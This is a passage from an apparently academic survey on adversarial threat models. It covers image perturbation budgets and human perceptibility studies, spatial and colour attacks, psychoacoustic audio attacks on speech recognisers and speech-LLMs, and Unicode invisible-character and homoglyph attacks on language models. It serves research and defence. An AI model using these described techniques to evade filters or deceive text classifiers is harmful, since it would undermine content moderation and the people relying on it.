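Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people to judge whether bird photographs had been altered. Each person saw 50 images: ten photographs, each shown clean and with ℓ∞ noise of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The instructions included examples of both obvious and barely visible noise. People did poorly at the smallest radii, but flagged most of the images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. So for these photographs, containment requires a radius below 4/255. The edge shift has an ℓ∞ size of 1, more than 60 times as large.

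This was a demanding test for the attacker because participants knew what the noise looked like and could compare several versions of each bird. The percentages are also not adjusted for the clean photographs that people flagged by mistake. Viewers in the M-Attack-V2 study flagged far fewer altered images at the same 8/255. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts examined physical adversarial examples and judged by majority vote that ℓ∞ noise of 16/255 was imperceptible.

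Some of this disagreement comes from differences in the viewers, the pictures and the task. But noise within the same radius can also vary a lot. *VeilLens* (2026) compared two attacks on street photographs, both limited to 8/255. One changed 99.3% of the pixels and the other 61.3%. The first attack's images were 7.7 times as far from the originals as the second's by LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal activations of a neural network. LPIPS only approximates what people see, but a gap that large makes it hard to treat "8/255" as a description of visibility.

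### When the correct label changes

Some perturbations inside the usual norm balls change an image so visibly that people give it a different label. These label changes are stronger evidence than a detection rate that the balls include perceptible perturbations, because two images that people label differently cannot look the same.

Sharif and colleagues tested this on 399 people, divided into three groups for each norm. One group labelled clean images, another labelled images altered to fool only the network, and the third labelled images altered to fool people too. The alterations in the last two groups had the same or similar norms. For ℓ0, a member of the team altered handwritten digits in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, an algorithm raised or lowered the images' structural similarity to the originals (SSIM, a score based on brightness, contrast and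 local pattern) while keeping the norm within its limit.

| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | Clean | Meant to fool only the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | About 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the share of answers that matched the original label. With about the same number of changed pixels, people read 97% of one set of digits correctly and 3% of the other. The two CIFAR-10 radii are large by current standards, since 0.1 is about three times 8/255 and an ℓ2 size of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues accept that perturbations within smaller radii might not fool people, but point out that smaller radii might also exclude some attacks that people don't notice.

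*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses this problem to build an attack. Its invariance-based adversarial examples are images altered so that the correct label changes but the network's answer does not. Ordinary adversarial examples instead exploit a network's reaction to changes it should ignore. Training for robustness in too large a ball makes a network vulnerable to the invariance-based kind, because it teaches the network to ignore changes that affect the correct label.

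To make such images for MNIST, they took a digit and searched the dataset for the most similar digit of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved the original towards that digit within the norm limit. They also made some images by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

An ℓ0 attack that changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average changed the label people gave to 55 of 100 digits. The automatic ℓ∞ attack changed the human label for 21% of digits at a radius of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, and the handmade images did so 88% of the time at 0.4. One network was proven to have an accuracy of at least 87% against any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. Consistent with the proof, it gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits. But it agreed with what people now saw in only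 63% of those cases, and in 12% for the handmade images. The proof was correct, but the set it covered included changes that alter which digit people see.

Robust training made networks more likely to miss a real change of digit. When the ℓ0 attack had changed the label that people gave, an undefended network agreed with the new label 80% of the time, while a network designed to resist ℓ0 changes agreed 38% of the time. Networks that had learned to ignore more noise missed these changes more often.

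Noise at the radii used for MNIST, 0.3 and 0.4, would be plainly visible on a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues give an example from ImageNet in which a pineapple replaces the goldfinch in a photograph. This change has an ℓ2 size of 19, but random noise of the same size on the same photograph is imperceptible. A network robust to all changes of that size would have to label the pineapple "goldfinch".

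They also proved that finding a distance that always respects labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Under such a distance, every image would be closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. One labelled example of each class would then be enough to classify every image correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. The theorem is about labels and does not directly limit how well a formula could predict visibility, but it suggests that a simple formula is unlikely to separate harmless changes from meaningful ones.

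### Invalid images in the main benchmark

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that perturbations within the field's most commonly used radius, 8/255 on CIFAR-10, can change the label people give an image. Their best network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack, a record at the time, and failed on the other 2,629. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the altered versions of those 2,629 images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images, some of which no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network, for instance because a horse now looked like some other animal.

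The three raters were all members of the research team, so the count of 727 is a rough estimate. The network also misclassified about 630 test images before any attack, and some of the invalid images may have been hard to recognise from the start, as many CIFAR-10 images are. But the attack clearly had an effect, because every rater did at least 21% worse on the altered images than on the clean versions.

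Noise that means nothing to a person can fool a weak network. As networks improve, the perturbations that still fool them may come closer to changing the image's content. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two pictures, altered by at most 8/255, that a lecture audience mislabelled the same way the attacked network did, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. This evidence is anecdotal, since there were only two pictures, the audience chose from a short list of answers, and Fort was defending his own method. It does fit what Bartoldson and colleagues found.

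A network could score 100% on the benchmark only by giving invalid images labels that people reject. If the three people could correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the altered test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues separately fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of training data, and these curves also level off near 90%. The best leaderboard model in Bunzel's survey scores 75.28%.

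Of the 2,629 images that fooled the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, 1,902 were valid, so most of its failures were real errors. Removing the invalid images from the test raised its score only to 79.49%. The standard ball therefore includes changes that alter the picture's meaning, but networks also make many errors inside it that people do not.

### "Bounded" instead of "imperceptible"

Some recent papers no longer call norm-bounded noise imperceptible. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) released 216,000 images, altered at ℓ∞ radii of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, for testing software that detects AI-generated pictures. They decline to call the noise imperceptible even at 8/255, and describe the perturbations at 16/255 and 32/255 as "bounded, worst-case perturbations". Average SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.85 at 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255.

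Attacks with an ℓ1 limit tend to make strong changes to a few values. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports that capping each change at 4/255 reduced the median LPIPS distance of one such attack by about 68%. The paper is also careful to present this as lower measured distortion, "not human imperceptibility". Duhme and colleagues still follow the older usage, introducing adversarial noise as "small and often imperceptible". Whether that description is accurate depends on the picture, the pattern of the noise and the viewer, none of which the radius specifies.

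## Models of small geometric and colour changes

A norm does not depend on where the changed pixels are, so a norm ball that includes a one-pixel shift also includes adding a black rectangle if that change has the same norm. Several other threat models allow large changes to pixel values if the changes follow a pattern. For example, an attacker may rotate the picture, but must rotate every pixel by the same angle. These models mostly limit the settings of a transformation, such as the angle, instead of the size of the noise.

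### Rotation and translation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, gave the attacker three numbers to choose: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. If the centre of the image is (0, 0), a pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

"Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness" (Engstrom et al., 2019) allows rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10.

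With only three settings, an attacker can try a grid of values. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image. This reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 92.6% to 2.8%. Picking the worst of ten random combinations reduced it to 20.1%, but a gradient search with 200 steps reduced it only to 62.7%. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so a gradient search tends to stop at a minor peak. A grid search that finds no error is also better evidence of robustness than a gradient search that finds none, although an angle between two grid points could still cause an error.

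Accuracy still fell to 6.6% when Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole rotated picture in view, so the errors were not caused by rotation cutting off the corners. Adversarial training on ℓ∞ noise gave little protection. Networks trained this way scored 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on MNIST, the latter worse than the 26.0% of a standard network. A better defence was to train on the worst of ten random transformations and then take a majority vote over several transformed copies of each test image. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the grid search to 82%.

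Anyone would notice that a photograph had been rotated by 30°, although Engstrom and colleagues chose their limits to keep the images visually similar to the originals. Rotation also caused most of the drop in accuracy, since the network kept 66.2% accuracy when the attacker could only shift the image and 24.7% when the attacker could only rotate it. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) rotated every CIFAR-10 test image by the same angle. Their standard network's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.6% at 5° and 64.1% at 20°. An attacker who picks the worst angle for each image would lower accuracy further, but much of the drop to 2.8% probably comes from rotations that people would see. Jordan and colleagues used a stricter limit of 7.5°.

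### Flow fields

A flow field gives each pixel its own shift, so it can bend a line or slightly widen one side of a face. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used flow fields in an attack called StAdv. For each pixel of the new image, the attacker chooses a horizontal and a vertical shift, which determine the point (u, v) in the original that supplies its colour. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the attacker chooses 2,048 numbers.

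The point (u, v) usually falls between pixels. StAdv therefore takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones, a method known as bilinear interpolation:

x′ᵢ = Σ x_q (1 − |u − u_q|)(1 − |v − v_q|), summed over the four neighbours q

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) uses the same rule in a later attack. Suppose a black pixel (0) has a white pixel (1) on its right, and the attacker reads the colour from 0.3 pixels to the right. The new value is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, a change of about 77 levels out of 255, far beyond the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8 levels. In a patch of plain blue sky, the same shift changes nothing. Jordan and colleagues point out that flow fields are therefore strong at the edges of objects and weak in flat areas, where added noise works better.

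To find a good flow field, StAdv minimises

L_adv + τ L_flow

L_adv is low when the network gives the wrong label the attacker wants. L_flow adds up the differences between the shifts of neighbouring pixels, and τ sets how much weight this smoothness gets. Xiao and colleagues set τ to 0.05 in their main experiments and searched with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser.

The penalty discourages jagged distortions but does not rule any out, so StAdv has no fixed set t(x). Moving the whole picture ten pixels sideways carries no penalty (L_flow = 0), because neighbouring pixels shift by the same amount. In practice, according to *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021), flow attacks mostly rearrange pixels within small regions, whatever the value of τ.

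Later versions added firm limits. Jordan and colleagues capped each pixel's shift at 1.6 pixels. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* defines an elastic threat model in which the attacker chooses a capped flow field and must then blur it, so nearby pixels move in similar ways. This set is hard to search, and the researchers were not confident that even 100 steps of PGD found the worst case.

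StAdv made a standard CIFAR-10 network give the attacker's chosen label 99.6% of the time. Against a copy trained on ℓ∞ noise, it succeeded 49.2% of the time, while two noise attacks succeeded 21–23%. This comparison favours StAdv because the noise attacks had a limit of 8 levels and StAdv had no fixed limit.

Xiao and colleagues also tested StAdv on 93 online participants. In each trial, participants saw an altered photograph beside its original for two seconds and chose which looked more realistic. They chose the altered one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the altered photographs looked natural, but weaker evidence that the changes were imperceptible, because people who saw a difference but could not tell which version was the original would also choose the altered one about half the time.

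### Colour functions

In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi proposed a threat model in which the attacker picks one function f and applies it to every pixel:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Two pixels that start with the same colour must end with the same colour. For example, the attacker can slightly lighten all pixels of one shade of red, but cannot lighten some and darken others. Laidlaw and Feizi argued that people are less likely to notice a uniform change than separate changes to each pixel, so the threat model can allow larger uniform changes.

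Their attack, ReColorAdv, treats each colour as a point in a three-dimensional space. The attacker sets the new colour at each point of a grid, and interpolation fills in the colours between grid points. There are two restrictions on f:

1. **Size:** no colour may move further than a fixed amount along any of the three axes.
2. **Smoothness:** similar colours should move in similar directions, so if green becomes lighter, yellow-green should too.

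ReColorAdv enforces the size limit exactly by cutting back any change that exceeds it. Smoothness is hard to enforce exactly, so it uses a penalty similar to StAdv's. The attack searches for f with PGD.

The choice of colour space affects which changes people notice. RGB measures red, green and blue, and equal distances in it can look very unequal. CIELUV has one axis for brightness (L) and two for hue and colourfulness (U and V), arranged so that equal distances look roughly equal. Laidlaw and Feizi allowed changes of up to 0.1 on each RGB axis, about 25 levels out of 255, and up to 0.06 on each CIELUV axis after rescaling the axes to run from 0 to 1. In one example, the RGB attack left bright green marks, while the CIELUV attack looked more realistic. The CIELUV attack was also stronger. It cut the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network from 92.2% to 3.0%, while the RGB attack cut it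 to 5.9%.

Converting images to greyscale before classifying them did not help against ReColorAdv, which can still change brightness, and accuracy fell to 4.1%. A network trained against ReColorAdv kept 45.8% accuracy, and one trained on ordinary ℓ∞ noise did slightly better, at 50.6%. Laidlaw and Feizi, who trained the first network, suggest that robustness carries over because both attacks change colours without moving anything in the image.

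The restrictions still allow some visible changes. When the grid had many brightness levels, the attack could turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. Laidlaw and Feizi reduced the CIELUV grid to 16 brightness levels, with 32 steps on each of the other two axes, which made the attack recolour light and dark parts more similarly. This grid still has 16,384 points with three numbers each, or 49,152 settings, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If few colours in the image repeat, f can therefore change many pixels almost independently.

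A colour function can also remove detail. If a sign has grey writing 20 levels darker than its background, f can lighten the writing by 10 levels and darken the background by 10, which erases the words and stays within the RGB limit. The smoothness penalty discourages this but does not rule it out.

Using a single function does not guarantee that a change is subtle. Shifting every pixel's hue and saturation by the same amounts fits the definition, but viewers in the *SCOOTER* study easily noticed such shifts. The cAdv attack from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) goes further and gives separate areas new colours.

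### Wasserstein balls

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, measured the cost of turning one image into another by moving brightness between pixels. They first scale each image so that its total brightness is 1. The Wasserstein distance is then

W(x, x′) = min Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

where Πᵢⱼ is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the two pixels. The minimum is over all ways of moving brightness that turn x into x′. The Wasserstein ball contains every image within a fixed distance of x.

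In a row of five pixels with values 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, each white pixel holds half of the total brightness. Shifting the row one pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, a Wasserstein distance of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. The ℓ∞ size of this change is also 1, the largest possible. Shifting the row by two pixels instead doubles the Wasserstein distance but leaves the ℓ∞ size the same.

PGD has to project each step back onto the ball, and there is no simple formula for this projection. Wong and colleagues used a fast approximation and let brightness move only within a 5-by-5 neighbourhood. At a radius of 0.1, equivalent to moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel, their attack reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 76%.

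Two later papers found problems with this work. Hu and colleagues noticed that the scaling step cancels out dimming, so dividing every pixel value by 30 produces a nearly black image at a Wasserstein distance of zero from the original. Dimming the MNIST test digits this way made the defended network misclassify 86% of them. Hu and colleagues corrected the definition by requiring total brightness to stay the same. They also took larger and better-directed search steps, which cut the defended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20% at a radius of about 0.1.

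*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) replaced the approximate projection with an exact one. At a radius of 0.005, the new attack reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network to 3.4% accuracy, while the earlier attack left it at 65.6% even with better settings. Wong and colleagues had observed that Wasserstein perturbations followed the shapes in the picture, which suggested that this threat model respects image content. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to smoothing in the approximation. Their exact attack moved only a few pixels.

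The usual radii are also too small for the changes that motivated the model. Moving a whole picture by one pixel produces a Wasserstein distance of 1, ten times the radius of 0.1. Hu and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.8 for rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 5°. Training against their Wasserstein attack raised accuracy on slightly blurred CIFAR-10 images from 35.1% to 69.5%, but did not improve it on slightly shifted ones.

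A larger radius would allow changes that are easy to see. A CIFAR-10 photograph with an average brightness of 0.5 has a total brightness of 512 across its 1,024 pixels. Turning one mid-grey pixel black and its neighbour white moves 0.5 units of brightness by one pixel, which is a distance of 0.5/512, or about 0.001. A radius of 0.1 therefore allows about 100 such pairs, enough to cover a fifth of the picture with black and white specks, but still excludes a one-pixel shift of the whole picture. The two-radius argument against norm balls applies here too.

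The same freedom makes robustness hard to certify. Wong and colleagues point out that a small perturbation can move any single pixel to its lowest or highest possible value, so interval bound propagation has to start from ranges too wide to prove anything.

### JPEG and other frequency limits

JPEG compression describes an image by patterns instead of individual pixels. As *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) explains, it converts the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, then divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) turns each block into 64 coefficients, one for each of 64 wave patterns. People are less sensitive to losses in high-frequency patterns, which vary quickly across the block, so JPEG rounds their coefficients more coarsely than those of low-frequency patterns.

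*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* uses these coefficients to define a threat model:

‖JPEG(x) − JPEG(x′)‖∞ ≤ ε

Here JPEG means the transform without the rounding. The attacker may change every coefficient by up to ε. PGD searches over the coefficients, and an inverse transform turns the result back into an image. In the paper's tests on 100 ImageNet classes, training on ℓ2 noise protected better against this attack than training on ℓ∞ noise. The researchers chose the largest values of ε to greatly reduce accuracy or to confuse people, so they did not intend changes of that size to be imperceptible.

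Each coefficient affects a whole block, which can make a change easy to see. The first coefficient sets the block's average brightness. In standard JPEG arithmetic, adding 80 to it brightens all 64 pixels by 10 levels, which would leave a faint square in a clear sky. The attack in *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) gives each coefficient its own limit, based on the just noticeable difference for that frequency. It sets no limit on pixel changes. A scaling factor can relax the frequency limits, which makes the attack succeed more often but lowers image quality.

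Other researchers keep a norm ball and search only its low-frequency changes. This intersection contains nothing outside the ball, but it can make the search easier. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports that random low-frequency noise fools networks much more often than ordinary random noise. According to *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), leading defences from a 2017 competition were far weaker against low-frequency attacks than against standard ones. However, *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) argues that people easily see low-frequency changes even when the pixel norm is small.

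An attacker may have little choice about which frequencies to change if the image will later be compressed. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which adds noise to photographs to stop people from using them to make deepfakes, measured how much of each coefficient survives JPEG compression. At a medium quality setting, about 80–90% of the lowest-frequency coefficients survived, compared with 15–20% of the highest-frequency ones. Noise at the highest frequencies is harder to see, but compression at that setting removes most of it.

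### Freedom and limits

The models differ widely in how much freedom they give the attacker.

| Threat model | Numbers the attacker sets for a CIFAR-10 image | Changes it includes that a small norm ball misses | Visible changes it can let in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and translation | 3 | Slight tilts and shifts | A photograph tilted by 30° |
| Flow field | 2,048 | Slight bending of outlines | Wavy edges on straight objects |
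| Colour function (ReColorAdv) | 49,152 | A slight tint or brightening of the whole picture | A white car with green and purple parts, if the brightness grid is too fine |
| Wasserstein ball | 3,072, with total brightness fixed | Small movements of fine detail | Scattered black and white specks |
| JPEG coefficients | Up to 3,072 | Stronger changes to fine texture | Faint squares in a smooth sky |

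Jordan and colleagues' rotation model includes images that their flow model excludes, even though flow fields are more flexible. Without a cap, a flow field could reproduce any small rotation by moving each pixel wherever the rotation would. But their cap is 1.6 pixels, and rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 7.5° moves its corners by about two pixels both horizontally and vertically.

Raising the flow cap to 2.5 pixels would include the rotation, but it would also let neighbouring pixels move that far in opposite directions, which can break an outline. A model with many settings needs tight limits to exclude such irregular changes, and those limits also exclude larger uniform changes that people might not notice. A model with three settings can allow the larger uniform changes without allowing irregular ones, but it cannot bend an outline or change a colour.

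## Imperceptible changes to sound and text

Most threat models for photographs limit changes to the pixels but don't establish whether a person would notice them. Researchers who attack speech recognition have a better starting point, because audio engineers already had a working model of which parts of a sound people can't hear. MP3 compression uses this model to decide which parts of a recording to discard.

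### How one sound hides another

A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible, which is called auditory masking. In frequency masking, the two sounds occur together and are close in pitch. For example, a tone at 1,000 Hz can hide a fainter one at 990 Hz. In temporal masking, the sounds share a frequency but occur at slightly different times. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) explains that the auditory system needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover from a loud sound, and may miss a quieter one in that time. A loud sound can also hide a quiet one just before it, but much more weakly.

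Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, calculate frequency masking in four steps.

1. Cut the recording into short overlapping windows and measure the energy at each frequency in each window.
2. Find the maskers, which are peaks that people could hear in silence and that are louder than anything close to them in pitch.
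3. Around each masker, draw a curve that falls away on both sides, showing how loud a neighbouring sound can be before people hear it.
4. Combine these curves with the threshold of hearing in silence.

The result is a threshold H(τ, k) for every moment τ and frequency k. The threat model allows any added sound whose level stays at or below H(τ, k) everywhere. It resembles an ℓ∞ ball with a separate radius for each moment and frequency, determined by the original recording. The attacker can add a fair amount of sound during a loud vowel but almost none during a pause, whereas an ordinary ℓ∞ ball allows equally strong noise in both.

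### Listening tests of masked attacks

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser. They wanted recordings that Kaldi would transcribe as a sentence of the attacker's choice while people heard the original. Taking their thresholds from MP3 compression, they required

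D(τ, k) ≤ H(τ, k) for every τ and k

where D is the level, in decibels, of the difference between the two recordings. A setting λ let the attack exceed the threshold by a chosen amount. An excess of 20 decibels (dB) means ten times the amplitude.

The search enforced this limit loosely, taking smaller steps where the change was near the threshold but not cutting back changes that had already crossed it. Even with no slack (λ = 0), changes to speech exceeded the thresholds by an average of 3.05 dB after 500 rounds. The limit also made the attack harder. Without it, Kaldi's transcripts had a word error rate of 1.43% against the attacker's sentence. With the limit and 20 dB of slack, the rate was 64.29%, or 36.43% when the attack chose better moments to hide each part of the sentence. Longer searches usually succeeded, and with no slack at most nine attempts in 100 failed after 5,000 rounds.

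In one listening test, 22 people transcribed original and altered recordings. Their word error rates were almost identical, at 12.59% and 12.61%, and nobody understood the hidden sentence. This shows that the original words remained intelligible, but not that the changes were inaudible, because people can understand speech through audible noise. In a second test, 27 listeners who passed the quality checks rated versions of nine recordings against the original. They preferred attacks that used the thresholds to attacks that did not, but usually rated the original higher still. Only one recording, of birdsong, had altered versions that often scored about the same as the original.

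Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a newer recogniser, and replaced the limit with a penalty:

L_net + α × average of max(level of the added sound − H, 0)

L_net is low when Lingvo outputs the attacker's sentence. The second term is zero if all the added sound lies below the threshold. The attack first finds a small change inside an ℓ∞ ball, then removes that bound and pushes the added sound below the threshold. It raises α while it is succeeding and lowers α when it fails. All 1,000 altered recordings produced the attacker's sentence.

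They then ran three listening experiments with 80 people, three of whom failed the checks. Everyone used headphones and could replay the recordings. The comparison attack was an earlier one with an ℓ∞ limit.

| Question | Unaltered audio | Masked attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain noise? | 19% yes | 23% yes | 66% yes |
| Which of these two sounds more natural? | 50% expected from guessing | 66% chose the original | 82% chose the original |
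| Are these two recordings identical? | 85% yes | 76% yes | 24% yes |

Masking clearly hides changes better than the ℓ∞ limit does. People who heard one recording at a time flagged the masked attack only four percentage points more often than clean audio, a difference that was not statistically significant. But each person took part in only one experiment, so the sample may have been too small to reveal a real difference. People who heard both versions could often pick out the original. The result also applies only to audio fed directly into the recogniser. When Qin and colleagues adapted the attack to work despite simulated room echoes, listeners heard noise in 83% of the altered recordings and 6% of the clean ones.

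### A stricter threshold

Because people could still hear some masked attacks, *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) lowered every threshold by 12 dB, to about a quarter of the amplitude. It also added temporal masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds up to 100 milliseconds after it and 20 milliseconds before it. PGD works well with this set because any added sound that exceeds the threshold at some moment and frequency can be turned down to it.

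Schwarzer and colleagues attacked four programs that remove background noise from speech. The attack could make all four output gibberish, though it failed more often on one because that program's gradients were unstable. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers then compared 12 clean recordings with their altered versions and told them apart 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They would be expected to score 59% if they heard a difference in 18% of trials and guessed in the rest. A conservative statistical test could not rule out pure guessing, but Schwarzer and colleagues concede that a less conservative one might.

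They also compared their limit with simpler limits on one recording. The original thresholds of Qin and colleagues, without the 12 dB reduction, gave the most audible artefacts. The standard calculation therefore allows some changes that people can hear, but a safety margin removes many of them and still allows strong attacks.

Some papers don't apply such a margin. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) tests limits up to 40 dB above the threshold, which is 100 times the threshold's amplitude. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025), which attacks language models that accept speech, uses an ℓ∞ limit and describes the result as effectively undetectable. But the attack plays a short sound before the speech begins, when there is little to mask it.

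### What masking leaves out

Even a perfect masking threshold would cover only part of the imperceptible set, because it is based on whether people can hear the added sound under the original. Suppose a recording of a steady 1,000 Hz tone starts half a millisecond late, the audio version of the one-pixel shift. Nobody would notice the delay, but it turns every peak of the wave into a trough. The difference between the two recordings is then a tone with twice the original's amplitude, far above any masking threshold.

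Masking can also help defenders. Eisenhofer and colleagues filtered out everything below the hearing threshold and all frequencies outside 200–7,000 Hz, then retrained Kaldi on the filtered recordings. Attacks hidden below the threshold stopped working because the filter removed them. An attacker who knew about the filter still succeeded on all 50 test recordings, but had to add louder noise.

Raising the filter's cut-off by 12 dB reduced the attacker's successes to two in 50, and in both cases the noise had far more energy than the speech. At 14 dB the attacker never succeeded, but the recogniser's word error rate on clean speech was 7.83%, compared with 5.90% for unmodified Kaldi. In a listening test with 355 people, Eisenhofer and colleagues found that attacks on the filtered system were significantly easier to hear. The filtered recogniser was still vulnerable to some changes, but filtering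 pushed the remaining attacks into a range that people can hear.

### Text that looks identical

Unicode is a standard that assigns a number to each character. Computers store text as these numbers, and software draws the characters on the screen using a font. People read the drawing, while a language model works from the numbers. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) exploit this difference with four kinds of change to Unicode text.

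| Change | Effect | Ordinary use of these characters |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Add characters that have no shape or width | Controlling how letters join in Persian |
| Look-alikes (homoglyphs) | Replace a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same | Writing Russian |
| Reordering controls | Display characters in a different order from the stored one | Quoting English in an Arabic newspaper |
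| Deletion controls | Add a character, then a backspace that removes it from view | Rarely needed in text meant for a model |

The tests covered eight models, including commercial services from Google and Microsoft, on tasks such as translation and detecting toxic comments. The attacker saw only the models' outputs. A single change often reduced performance substantially, and three were enough to break most models. For one toxic-comment detector, three of the four kinds of change cut performance by up to 75%, while invisible characters had no effect, probably because the software discarded them. Search engines were vulnerable too. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same phrase with 250 invisible characters returned none until Google learned of the problem.

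### An exact definition

Let R(x) be the picture that a particular font and program draw from the stored text x. Much of the imperceptible set is then

S(x) = { x′ : R(x′) = R(x) }

If two strings produce identical pictures, no viewer can tell them apart, however long they look or whatever instructions they receive, so this set is guaranteed to contain only imperceptible changes. A program can check whether a changed string belongs to the set by drawing it and the original and comparing the pixels. Small changes also cannot add up to a visible one, as they can when someone brightens a photograph 60 times, because if picture A is identical to B, and B to C, then A is identical to C. The title of *Bad Characters* contains 1,000 invisible characters.

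Boucher and colleagues use a broader definition that also includes visible differences too subtle for the average reader to notice in common fonts, such as "rn" in place of "m", which look very similar in many fonts. Rendering equality misses these cases, which again depend on the reader's perception. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) goes further and calls any change that preserves meaning imperceptible, including synonyms, which are plainly perceptible by the definition used for photographs.

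Because S(x) is defined exactly, a defence can also cover all of it. Suppose a cleaning step c converts all strings that look identical into one standard string. Then c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in S(x), so the classifier receives the same input and must give the same answer. This works for any classifier and needs no adversarial training.

Boucher and colleagues approximated such a step by rendering the text as an image and then applying optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts pictures of text into characters. On a translation model, this blocked every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used look-alikes. Identical images should give identical OCR output, so the attacks that still worked probably used look-alikes that looked slightly different from the originals. OCR also made mistakes on ordinary text, which lowered translation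 scores by 6.2%.

### Fonts and languages

Whether two strings look identical depends on the software that displays them. A font may lack a shape for a rare character and show a placeholder box, or may show a character that is normally invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) examined 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet. It found 130 that were invisible in all three, but warned that some might appear in other programs. A defender who does not know which font the reader will use therefore cannot identify exactly which changes are imperceptible.

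Simple cleaning rules can also damage legitimate text. The zero-width non-joiner, which keeps neighbouring letters from joining, has no visible effect in most languages, but Persian uses it in many prefixes, suffixes and compound words. Deleting it everywhere would change how those words look. Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike with a Latin letter would turn Russian words into mixtures of Cyrillic and Latin letters that a model may never have seen in training.

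Sometimes the stored characters also carry information that the displayed text lacks. The Russian word for "litter" looks just like the English word "cop" in most fonts, so a reader who sees it without context cannot know which is meant. A translation program can distinguish the two words by their stored characters, unless a cleaning step has replaced the look-alike letters with the same characters.

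### Invisible text and current language models

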